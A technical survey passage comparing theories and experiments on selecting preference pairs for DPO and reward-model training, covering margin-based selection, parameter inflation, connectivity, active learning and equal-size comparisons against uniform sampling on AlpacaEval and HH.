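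With errors, Jensen's inequality applies, which means that the average of a curve that bends downwards lies below the curve's value at the average point. The logistic function bends downwards wherever its input is positive, so if $\zeta$ averages zero and is small compared with $m$, then $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m+\zeta)] < \sigma(m)$. The right-hand side is now too low for $\omega^*$, and the fitted weights shrink towards zero. With many weights, the inequality implies only that the loss at $\omega^*$ falls if all of them shrink in proportion, so individual weights can still grow.

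Suppose there is one feature, $\Delta\phi = 1$ for every pair, the true weight is 2, and the error is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Without errors, 88.1% of labels would favour the better response. With them, the share is 95.3% when the error is +1 and 73.1% when it is −1, an average of 84.2%. The weight that produces this average is 1.67. With errors of ±4, the weight drops to 0.23. As the errors grow without limit, the labels approach coin tosses and the weight approaches zero.

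Now suppose a research group keeps only the pairs whose observed margin, $m+\zeta$, is above 2, which are the pairs with an error of +1. Their labels favour the better response 95.3% of the time, and the fitted weight becomes 3. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and give two reasons for it. First, the logistic curve is nearly flat at large margins, so an error there seldom reverses a label. Second, the selected pairs are disproportionately those whose errors supported the label. The second reason is weaker when the margins and labels come from different models.

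Deng and colleagues argue that inflation compensates for shrinkage. In this example it overcompensates, since the full dataset gives a weight that is 0.33 too low and the selected pairs give one that is 1 too high. Inflation is itself a bias, and the argument doesn't determine the cut-off at which the two biases cancel. In the extreme case, where some set of weights ranks every selected pair correctly, scaling those weights up keeps lowering the loss, so there is no finite optimum. Deng and colleagues therefore consider regularization (a penalty on extreme parameters) or early stopping indispensable.

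Lowering $\beta$ also corrects proportional shrinkage, and it is simpler than selecting data. The DPO solution depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so shrinking every reward from 2 to 1.67 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.12. Selection can help more when errors distort some pairs more than others. But if the errors are systematic, for example because the labeller likes long responses, they no longer average out, and the pairs with the largest observed margins may be the most biased. The argument also uses the expected loss, which treats data as unlimited. A uniform sample then has the same optimum as the full dataset, so the theory can't predict a gain from using more data.

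### Why the chosen response may matter more

A large margin can come from a very good chosen response or a very bad rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen response matters more. They write $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of chosen responses in the data and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of rejected ones. They assume that the two responses in a pair come independently from these distributions.

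Take two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's odds match the ratio of these two products. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that makes the implicit reward of each response $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, and the tuned model becomes

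$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive the same log ratio for reward models. They also prove that pairs with independent responses always fit the Bradley-Terry model, and that any preferences that fit it could have come from such pairs.

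An invented example shows what the formula implies. A prompt has four possible responses, from A (excellent) to D (awful). The reference model gives each a probability of 25%, and $\beta = 1$. The middle columns list the percentages of A, B, C and D among the chosen and the rejected responses.

| Case | Chosen | Rejected | Tuned model gives A | Tuned model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60, 36, 2, 2 | 10, 20, 60, 10 | 75% | 22% |
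| Rejected responses mostly D instead of C | 60, 36, 2, 2 | 10, 20, 10, 60 | 75% | 22% |
| Chosen responses mostly B instead of A | 36, 60, 2, 2 | 10, 20, 60, 10 | 53% | 44% |
| A rejected more often than B | 60, 36, 2, 2 | 20, 10, 60, 10 | 44% | 53% |

The second row shows Pan and colleagues' main point. Making the rejected responses much worse changes nothing for A and B, because it alters the ratio only for responses that people hardly ever choose, but making the chosen responses worse does damage. The last row shows the limit of this claim. The formula treats the two distributions symmetrically, so rejected responses matter just as much when they include good ones.

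This gives contrast a smaller role than the margin argument does. Some contrast is necessary, because if the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and the model stays near its reference. But Pan and colleagues think a wider gap helps mainly because people produce it by generating more candidates and keeping the best, which raises the quality of the chosen response. In their experiments, chosen quality had a larger effect than the size of the gap. On this view, part of the gain from ranking pairs by margin may come from the good responses it brings in, and ranking by response quality, as in Lee and colleagues' "Quality-Only", selects for those responses more directly.

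Another theorem in the work covers an online version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current model generates new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, training nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. At a margin near zero, every pair has about the same weight in the gradient, and the terms that lower the probability of the model's own samples average to zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves the terms that raise the probability of the chosen responses and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation gets worse as margins grow, because the weights then differ between pairs.

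Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of an excellent response unchanged if that response never occurs in the data. This does not hold exactly for a real language model, because its responses share parameters and training on one answer also changes similar answers. However, the loss still contains no direct signal for a missing response, so it is worth checking that a selected subset covers good responses as well as clear preferences.

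The main formula is hard to apply to a real dataset. Most responses appear only once, as either chosen or rejected, so the observed ratio is infinite or zero and the outcome depends on how the network generalizes. Independence also fails when a reward model picks the best and worst responses from one pool of candidates.

### How fast different samplers converge

Some proofs compare sampling rules by training speed. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Shi, Zhou and Du study training that draws new pairs of responses at every step. Their "uniform sampler" gives every possible response to a prompt the same chance, which differs from drawing existing pairs uniformly from a dataset. They measure the remaining error on two responses as the true reward difference minus the implicit margin, which $M_{+}$ also estimates.

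Shi and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate parameter for every response, and exact gradients, meaning that each update uses the true average over all pairs. With uniform sampling, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, in which each update removes a fixed share of the error. Their own sampler mixes uniform draws with pairs that tend to combine a high-reward response and a low-reward one. Its error is at most $0.5^{2^T-1}$, which is quadratic convergence, where the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each update. After five updates, the bounds are 0.07 for uniform sampling and about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ for their sampler. The uniform bound takes 41 updates to get that low. Their sampler requires the true rewards, which are unavailable in practice, but a version that uses implicit rewards instead still achieves $0.611^{2^T-1}$.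 They also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling can't do better than linear convergence.

The advantage comes from the slope of the logistic curve. DPO compares probabilities, so an error in the reward difference $z$ affects the gradient in proportion to the slope at $z$, and a single learning rate can't suit pairs with different slopes. Sampling each pair in proportion to one over its slope removes this mismatch. Since

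$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

the uniform draws supply the 2 and the contrasting draws supply the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives 4 for a tie and 5.09 for the widest possible gap. The sampler therefore draws the most contrasting pairs only 27% more often than ties, a far gentler preference than keeping the top tenth of a dataset.

The result also doesn't show that a faster sampler produces a better final model, because with exact gradients all of these samplers converge to the same optimum. Real training estimates gradients from small batches. In that setting, Shi and colleagues prove that their samplers reduce the error at a linear rate to about the level of the noise, but they leave open whether uniform sampling is slower.

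The samplers share an optimum because the model in these proofs can fit every preference perfectly. When a model cannot, Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training finds a compromise that weights each comparison in proportion to how often it occurs. Selection then affects what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. A model trained on a subset full of easy comparisons fits those best and makes its errors on the comparisons left out.

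Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, also argue that large margins speed up training. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient that occurs during training. One term of the bound contains the factor $1 + \mu\gamma c_0$, where $\gamma$ is the share of pairs on which both the reward margin and the model's own margin are large, $\mu$ is how many times more often the sampler draws such pairs than uniform sampling would, and $c_0$ is a constant between −1 and −0.75. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c_0 = -0.9$, the factor is 0.82 under uniform sampling and 0.46 when the sampler draws these pairs three times as often.

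As printed, however, the theorem restricts $\mu$ to values below 1, which would make large-margin pairs rarer than under uniform sampling and loosen the limit on the gradient (to 0.91 for $\mu = 0.5$). The speed-up that Su and colleagues infer would require a $\mu$ above 1. Even then, a tighter limit on the gradient is weak evidence for a better model, because gradients are also small on pairs that the model already ranks confidently, which are the pairs that Huang and colleagues' alignment potential discards.

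### Margin against connectivity

Keeping only clear comparisons may leave gaps between them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse this trade-off for a common way to make pairs. The developer generates $N$ candidate responses to a prompt ($N$ here isn't the dataset size), then labels the best as chosen and either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. To get exact formulas, they mostly study a variant in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw.

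Larger $N$ widens the margins that a reward model learns. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the generator's responses that are no better than $y$. When the rejected response is a random draw, the learned margin between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is

$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a bounded term}$$

For responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles, each additional candidate adds about 0.69 to the margin. With many possible responses, the better of the two is chosen in 67% of comparisons between them when $N = 2$ and in 99% when $N = 8$. With a wider margin, it takes a larger estimation error for the reward model to put two responses in the wrong order.

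The drawback lies in which responses are compared. The data can be drawn as a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that are compared. The table gives the share of comparisons on each line when a generator produces four responses, A (best) to D (worst), equally often. It excludes draws in which the chosen and rejected responses are identical.

| Line | Random rejected, $N=2$ | Random rejected, $N=8$ | Worst-of-$N$ rejected, $N=2$ | Worst-of-$N$ rejected, $N=8$ |
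|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 25% | 33% | 12% | 0.4% |
| A–C | 21% | 30% | 18% | 9% |
| A–D | 17% | 30% | 24% | 81% |
| B–C | 17% | 3% | 16% | 0.9% |
| B–D | 13% | 3% | 18% | 9% |
| C–D | 8% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.4% |

As $N$ grows, the graph approaches a star around A if the rejected response is chosen at random, and the single line A–D if it is the worst response. A reward model can still compare B with C indirectly, through their results against A. But at $N = 8$ in the random version, A beats B in 90% of their comparisons and beats C in 99.6%. Telling B from C therefore requires measuring how rarely A loses to each, which takes a lot of labels.

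Connectivity is a number that captures this loss. For training comparisons $P$, test comparisons $Q$ and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible reward functions, it is

$$\lambda(P,Q) = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the margin that reward function $f$ gives a pair. A value near zero means that two reward functions can agree almost completely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, so the training data can't show which of them is right. As $N$ rises, the limits that Pukdee and colleagues prove for $\lambda$ include terms that shrink exponentially. In their bound on accuracy, the estimation error is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, so the gain from wider margins competes directly with the loss of connectivity.

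They conclude that $N$ should be smaller when the label budget is larger. On synthetic data, $N = 2$ matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it led $N = 8$ by up to 10 points of accuracy. This reversal didn't appear on UltraFeedback prompts, where 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. Selecting better pairs therefore cut the number needed to a quarter but doubled the number of responses generated. Both experiments measured the accuracy of a reward model, and neither used that model to train a chat model.

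Connectivity is defined for any set of comparisons, including a subset chosen by margin. A filter that keeps the widest margins tends to remove lines such as B–C, while a uniform sample keeps every line in roughly its original proportion. This is the best theoretical argument for uniform sampling, and it is strongest when the tuned model must choose between responses of similar quality.

### When uniform sampling is provably worse

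In active learning, the pairs have no labels yet, and the learner picks which ones to send to a labeller, usually based on the answers so far. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that uniform sampling can fail in this setting. Their proof constructs a single unfavourable case, so it does not establish how common such cases are.

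The case has $M$ prompts with two responses each, a linear reward with two features, and a budget of $k$ labels, far fewer than $M$. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is $(1, 0)$ for every prompt but one. For the odd prompt, it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha\,(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ with $\alpha = 2\log(M-1)$, which gives every prompt the same true margin, $\alpha/2$. With probability at least $1 - 2k/M$, a uniform sample misses the odd prompt and all its labels are correct. The best-fitting weights of the permitted size are then $(\alpha, 0)$, which rank the responses correctly for every ordinary prompt and wrongly for the odd one. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the probability of this outcome is at least 90%, and the reward lost on the odd prompt is 9.2.

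The result depends on Das and colleagues' choice to measure failure by the reward lost on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The guarantee also no longer holds once the budget reaches half the number of prompts. So uniform sampling is provably worse when the budget is small, some knowledge is available only from rare prompts, and the rare prompts count as much as all the others together. A safety team might well accept the last condition, because one dangerous answer can outweigh thousands of good ones. A win rate would barely change with such a failure, because it averages over prompts.

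Their alternative, active preference optimization (APO), always requests a label for the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain given the labels so far. In the constructed case, it would reach the odd prompt by its second label. In general, Das and colleagues prove that the worst-prompt loss falls roughly as $\sqrt{\kappa/k}$. The constant $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the permitted rewards, and it grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. In their own unfavourable case, $\kappa$ is about $M^2$, so when $M$ is large and $k$ is well below $M$, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

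The theorem also doesn't support selecting for large margins. All the prompts in the constructed case have the same true margin, so ranking by margin can't identify the odd one. Selecting for features that the sample doesn't yet cover can.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the worst-prompt measure and aim instead to get the direction of preference right for every pair. They argue for labelling near-ties, because a pair with a wide margin needs only a rough estimate to settle its direction. In their example, $d$ pairs have unrelated features, and all but one have a reward difference of 1. The last has a small difference $\varepsilon$. A method that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and so does uniform sampling, since it gives the difficult pair only one label in $d$. Their method needs about $d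 + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This advice is the opposite of Deng and colleagues', and the two groups make different assumptions about errors. Zhao and Jun assume that labels vary only as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and that the learner can ask about the same pair again until the variation averages out. Under those conditions, a label on a tie carries 5.5 times as much information about the weights as a label on a pair with a margin of 3 and the same features. In a fixed dataset, each pair usually has one label, possibly from a biased labeller, and a small error most easily reverses that label when the pair is nearly tied. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with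 random selection in online DPO on modern models.

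## Equal-size comparisons on fixed datasets

The theorems support selecting pairs with wide margins under some assumptions, and near-ties or uniform sampling under others, so we need experiments to choose between them. The most direct experiments compare a selected subset with a uniform sample of the same size, both drawn from a dataset that is already labeled.

### A small model and 2,000 pairs

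Deng and colleagues first tested BeeS on Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. They took subsets of 2,000 pairs (between 2% and 3.3% of the data) from each of three datasets, TL;DR, HH and UltraFeedback, and trained the model on each subset with DPO. For TL;DR and HH, GPT-4 judged the tuned model's responses to 400 test prompts against the dataset's chosen responses. For UltraFeedback, it judged the tuned model's responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts against those of text-davinci-003.

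Deng and colleagues compared BeeS with nine simpler rules, each of which selects the pairs with the most positive, near-zero or most negative values of the explicit margin, the implicit margin or the IFD difference. The table gives win rates in percent. The scores before tuning come from the first version of their paper.

| Training data | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | 34.00 | 70.25 | 61.49 |
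| Uniform sample | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
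| IFD difference, most positive | 1.75 | 11.25 | 72.05 |
| IFD difference, near zero (Low-Gap) | 41.25 | 90.00 | 83.60 |
| IFD difference, most negative | 55.25 | 64.50 | 54.53 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

BeeS was the only rule that beat uniform sampling on all three datasets. Its selection gain was 36.75 points on TL;DR, 6.00 on HH and 8.82 on UltraFeedback. With 400 prompts, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3.5 points, so the gain on HH is about two and a half standard errors and the gain on TL;DR is far larger than chance would explain. On HH, the full dataset scored 1.75 points higher than BeeS, too small a difference to show which is better.

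On TL;DR, the model trained on the BeeS selection scored 46.5 points higher than the one trained on the full dataset. The full dataset is a weak baseline here because training on it raised the model's score by less than 3 points, while training on the uniform sample raised it by 12.5.

Combining the two margins also helped most on TL;DR. Training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins left the model slightly worse than before tuning, but adding the implicit margin to the explicit margin raised the score from 66.25 to 83.25. The implicit margin may therefore help reject pairs that the reward model ranks too highly, even when the pairs with the largest implicit margins are themselves poor training data.

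Several rules did much worse than uniform sampling. Tuning on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins left the model worse than before tuning on every dataset, and the pairs with the most negative explicit margins had the same effect on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues conclude that some pairs are toxic. The harm did not show in the training loss, which fell about as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones. A uniform sample contains some harmful pairs, so part of the selection gain must come from leaving them out. Sampling uniformly from the pairs with positive margins would show how large that part is, but the experiment has no such control.

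Models trained on pairs with explicit or implicit margins near zero scored 3 to 10 points lower than those trained on uniform samples. The Low-Gap rule, which uses IFD to measure similarity, scored 5.25 points lower than uniform sampling on TL;DR, 5.75 points higher on HH and almost the same on UltraFeedback. All three metrics cluster around zero, and the rules draw at random from a band there, so these subsets may resemble a uniform sample without the extremes.

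Selecting the pairs with the largest IFD differences produced the worst scores, 1.75% on TL;DR and 11.25% on HH. Under the original definition of IFD, a high score means that the prompt does little to help predict the response, so this rule may have picked pairs whose chosen response fits the prompt worse than the rejected one. That would explain why the opposite rule beat uniform sampling on TL;DR, but not why both rules did worse than uniform sampling on the other two datasets.

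### Selection gain and quantity gain in four settings

In the second experiment, Deng and colleagues used two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, a base model that they fine-tuned on demonstrations and Meta's instruct model. They drew subsets of 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, from UltraFeedback and from Llama-UltraFeedback, a version whose responses come from the instruct model and are therefore on-policy only for that model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

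| Model and dataset | Before tuning | Uniform ($U$) | BeeS ($S$) | Full ($F$) | Selection gain | Quantity gain | $S - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 9.61 | 12.33 | 19.53 | 17.32 | 7.20 | 4.99 | 2.21 |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.92 | 22.74 | 30.03 | 28.64 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.39 |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 9.61 | 11.58 | 21.67 | 19.92 | 10.09 | 8.34 | 1.75 |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 22.92 | 31.51 | 36.36 | 32.31 | 4.85 | 0.80 | 4.05 |

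In the first row, choosing the 6,000 pairs with BeeS instead of at random added 7.20 points. Adding the other 55,000 pairs to the random 6,000 added 4.99, so BeeS beat the full dataset by 2.21. In all four settings, both gains are positive, as in case A of the invented example, and the selection gain is larger.

The headline figure, BeeS's 4.05-point advantage over the full dataset, is a poor guide to how well the method selects. It is the largest such advantage, but it comes from the setting where BeeS's selection gain is smallest. The advantage is large there because training on the full dataset did little better than training on a uniform 10% sample.

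The extra pairs added little only when the instruct model was trained on Llama-UltraFeedback, whose responses it had written itself. There, a uniformly sampled tenth of the dataset produced 8.59 of the 9.39 points gained from the full dataset, or 91%. For the base model, a uniform tenth of the same dataset produced 19% of the full gain. The instruct model gained 5.90 points from the extra pairs in UltraFeedback, and the base model gained 8.34 from those in Llama-UltraFeedback, so neither the instruct model nor the dataset alone explains the small gain.

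This suggests, but doesn't establish, that a model learns quickly from comparisons between its own responses and that further pairs of the same kind are largely redundant. A full run also makes about ten times as many updates, so training on a uniform tenth may simply leave the base model undertrained on unfamiliar responses. Each figure also comes from one training run and one uniform sample. Deng and colleagues did no repeat runs because they considered such experiments costly and "relatively robust".

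Raw win rates show a similar but less clear pattern. In table order, the selection gains are 8.13, 5.87, 10.50 and 4.55 points, and the quantity gains are 4.34, 1.95, 6.94 and 0.52 points. With 805 prompts, the smallest selection gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so on its own it is not clearly above zero. Neither are the instruct model's two quantity gains, which makes it less certain that this model needed more off-policy pairs than on-policy ones. All four selection gains are positive, which is stronger evidence than any one of them.

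Selection rules simpler than BeeS achieve most of the gain. The table gives their length-controlled gains over uniform sampling in the same four settings.

| Rule | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest explicit margin | 4.28 | 3.54 | 9.53 | 3.59 |
| Largest implicit margin | 7.00 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 2.20 |
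| Low-Gap | 1.60 | 5.45 | −0.46 | 3.44 |
| BeeS | 7.20 | 7.29 | 10.09 | 4.85 |

BeeS scores only 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than selection by the better of the two margins alone. But the implicit margin is better on UltraFeedback and the explicit margin is better on Llama-UltraFeedback, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Combining them helps mostly by avoiding the risk of choosing the worse one.

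Even the small lead over the full dataset can depend on details of the method. In the first version of their paper, Deng and colleagues reported a length-controlled score of 28.30 for the instruct model on UltraFeedback when they combined margins multiplicatively, slightly below the full dataset's 28.64. In the later version, the score for BeeS is 30.03. The other three length-controlled scores in the BeeS column are the same in both versions.

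### A smaller β, other models and other losses

All four settings used $\beta = 0.1$. Deng and colleagues also lowered $\beta$ to 0.01 for the instruct model on Llama-UltraFeedback and varied the subset size. There, 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS gave about the same result as all 59,876. Their curve over subset sizes covers only BeeS subsets, so it doesn't show how much selection improves on uniform sampling. A uniform sample of 3,000 might also have come close to the full dataset, since a uniform tenth came within a point of it at $\beta = 0.1$.

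Changing $\beta$ had a larger effect than selecting the data. In the first version of Deng and colleagues' paper, training on all of Llama-UltraFeedback for two passes gave a length-controlled win rate of 38.65 at $\beta = 0.01$, compared with 32.31 at 0.1. This 6.3-point improvement required no data selection and exceeds the 4.85 points that BeeS added to uniform sampling. Selection still helped at the lower $\beta$, where the BeeS subset reached 43.66. SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference model, reached 43.72 on the full dataset, so changing the loss function can help as much as selection and a lower $\beta$ together.

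A low $\beta$ is risky when the subset contains only pairs with wide margins. With $\beta = 0.01$ and two passes over 6,000 pairs selected by a single margin, Llama and Mistral models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. During the Mistral run, the log-probability of chosen responses dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The DPO loss permits both to fall as long as the gap between them grows. A lower learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented the collapse, which is consistent with the theoretical warning that selecting for margin needs regularization or early stopping.

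The 8-point gain at the top of Deng and colleagues' headline range comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate was 18.00 after training on the full dataset and 26.04 after training on the BeeS selection. The first version of the paper reports 19.42 for the uniform baseline, which the later version omits. The selection gain is therefore 6.62, and the quantity gain is −1.42. By raw win rate, the selection gain is 3.89 and the quantity gain is +2.13. The quantity gain changes sign because the model trained on all the data wrote answers 2.6 times as long as the model trained on the uniform sample did. It had learned to add hyperlinks, apparently to make its answers seem more credible.

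For two Qwen-2.5 instruct models, Deng and colleagues compared BeeS only with training on the full dataset. BeeS's length-controlled win rate was 6.5 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter model (46.20 to 39.67) but only 0.2 points higher on the 14-billion-parameter one (50.20 to 49.99), where its raw win rate was 2.9 points higher. Without a uniform-sampling baseline, it is unclear whether selection became less effective on the larger model or training on the full dataset worked better there.

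The subsets also worked with losses other than DPO's. IPO (identity preference optimization), KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) all learn from preference data but penalize mistakes differently. On the base model, BeeS subsets beat the full dataset under all three losses, and Deng and colleagues report an improvement of over 12% for IPO. On the instruct model, BeeS won most but not all comparisons. The gap between a uniform sample and the full dataset varied across losses, so the effect of data quantity depends on the training algorithm as well as on the data.

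### The top 40% by alignment potential

A selected 10% of a dataset shares, on average, only 10% of its pairs with a uniform sample of the same size. When both subsets contain 40% of the data, the expected overlap rises to 40%, which leaves less room for a selection gain. Huang and colleagues still found a gain at 40%. They ranked on-policy pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, then trained with SimPO on the top 40% under each metric, about 24,000 pairs.

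Selecting for alignment potential, the explicit margin minus the implicit one, gave the best result on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its selection gain in length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting for a large explicit margin or a small implicit one also improved the models, but by less. The comparison doesn't include a run on the full dataset, so it can't be used to measure a quantity gain.

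Alignment potential kept its lead when Huang and colleagues replaced SimPO with DPO for Gemma, and when they used pairs labelled by the reward model PairRM for Llama. The Llama test used the same dataset and starting model as Deng and colleagues' on-policy setting. Both methods beat uniform sampling there, although BeeS favours large implicit margins and alignment potential penalizes them. The two groups compute the implicit margin differently, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Both methods also favour large explicit margins, and in Deng and colleagues' experiment, selecting pairs by explicit margin alone produced 3.59 points of the 4.85-point gain. This shared preference may therefore account for much of both methods' gains.

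Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for their result. In a simplified model with known rewards and ideal learning rates, they prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining error takes less than half as many updates as uniform sampling to reach a given accuracy. If this speedup carries over to real training, a selected subset will score higher after a fixed number of passes, even if longer training would bring the uniform sample to the same level.

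### Wide margins in human-labelled data

Reward models labeled the pairs in the 40% comparison, so the metric and the label came from the same source. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested a similar idea on the human labels of HH. They trained a reward model on all the training data and ranked every pair by its absolute explicit margin, which they call preference difference. They then trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90% of the ranking, and others on random samples of the same sizes, and used each one to tune a chat model by reinforcement learning.

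GPT-4 compared the tuned models' replies with the chosen responses in HH on 512 test prompts. For all three starting models, tuning on the selected data worked better than tuning on a random sample of the same size, at nearly every size. Lin and colleagues tabulate the best size for each method.

| Starting model | Before RL | Full dataset | Best uniform sample | Best selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
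| OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.14 | 64.84 | 61.52 (70% of data) | 69.92 (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.12 | 80.08 | 80.47 (40%) | 89.84 (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 47.07 | 64.26 | 68.75 (60%) | 75.00 (50%) |

The last two columns compare different sizes, but they still set a lower limit on the gain from selection at equal size. Uniform sampling can't have scored higher at selection's best size than at its own, so the gain at selection's best size is at least 8.4 points for OpenLLaMA, 9.4 for Llama-2 and 6.3 for Mistral. These figures are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues chose the best size using the same test results.

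A separate check supports the idea that wide preference margins indicate reliable labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained on only the pairs with the smallest margins were less than 50% accurate.

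However, reward models trained on selected data identified the preferred response in test pairs only about as often as those trained on random samples. As Lin and colleagues cut the data, the average probability that the reward model assigned to the labelled preference rose with selected data and fell with random data. This looks like the parameter inflation that Deng and colleagues describe. It also suggests that some of the chat models' improvement could have come from weaker regularization, since larger rewards have the same effect as a smaller $\beta$ unless the training procedure rescales them.

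The same approach worked without a separate reward model. For DPO on Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues ranked pairs by the absolute implicit margin of a model already trained on HH. The best selected subset, 60% of the data, scored 73.63, compared with 66.82 for the full dataset. The best uniform sample scored 62.21, so selection gained at least 11.4 points over uniform sampling at 60%.

Lin and colleagues found the best trade-off when they kept between 50% and 60% of HH, and results generally worsened as they cut further. They suspect that the most consistent pairs teach an oversimplified preference, which fits the theoretical concern that filtering for wide margins removes comparisons between responses of similar quality. But Deng and colleagues got good results with about 2% of HH, so the dataset alone doesn't determine how much data can be cut before results worsen.

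### Good responses that are hard to tell apart

Lee and colleagues look at the opposite end of the margin ranking, selecting responses with high average quality and low variance. They scored responses by similarity to GPT-4o's answers and used these scores to select a third of UltraFeedback. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on this subset with both DPO and SimPO, and compared the results with training on a random third, the third with the highest variance and the full dataset. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates.

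| Model and loss | Before tuning | Uniform third | High quality, low variance | High variance | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 4.30 | 6.82 | 6.65 | 6.86 | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 4.30 | 4.77 | 5.79 | 5.03 | 5.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 3.95 | 13.47 | 17.73 | 8.59 | 18.19 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 3.95 | 4.90 | 25.24 | 4.23 | 17.54 |

For Llama, the selection gain was 4.26 points with DPO and 20.34 with SimPO. For Mistral, it was −0.17 with DPO and 1.02 with SimPO. Selection also helped more with SimPO on the other two benchmarks, MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, where it raised the win rate by 14 to 21 points across both models. With DPO, the change was between −0.3 and 3.9 points.

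The very large SimPO gains should be read cautiously because the models seem to have learned very little from uniform samples under SimPO. Training on a uniform third hardly moved either model from its starting point, while the same pairs under DPO more than tripled Llama's score. The selected subset may therefore have helped mainly by getting training started. Lee and colleagues repeated one set of runs with three random seeds. Their text describes these runs as SimPO, but the scores match the DPO results. The selected third averaged 16.8 on AlpacaEval, the uniform third 13.2 and the full dataset 18.0, with standard deviations below 1. The selection gain of 3.6 points is well supported, and the quantity gain is slightly larger at 4.8. On MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, the repeated runs show no clear selection gain in win rate.

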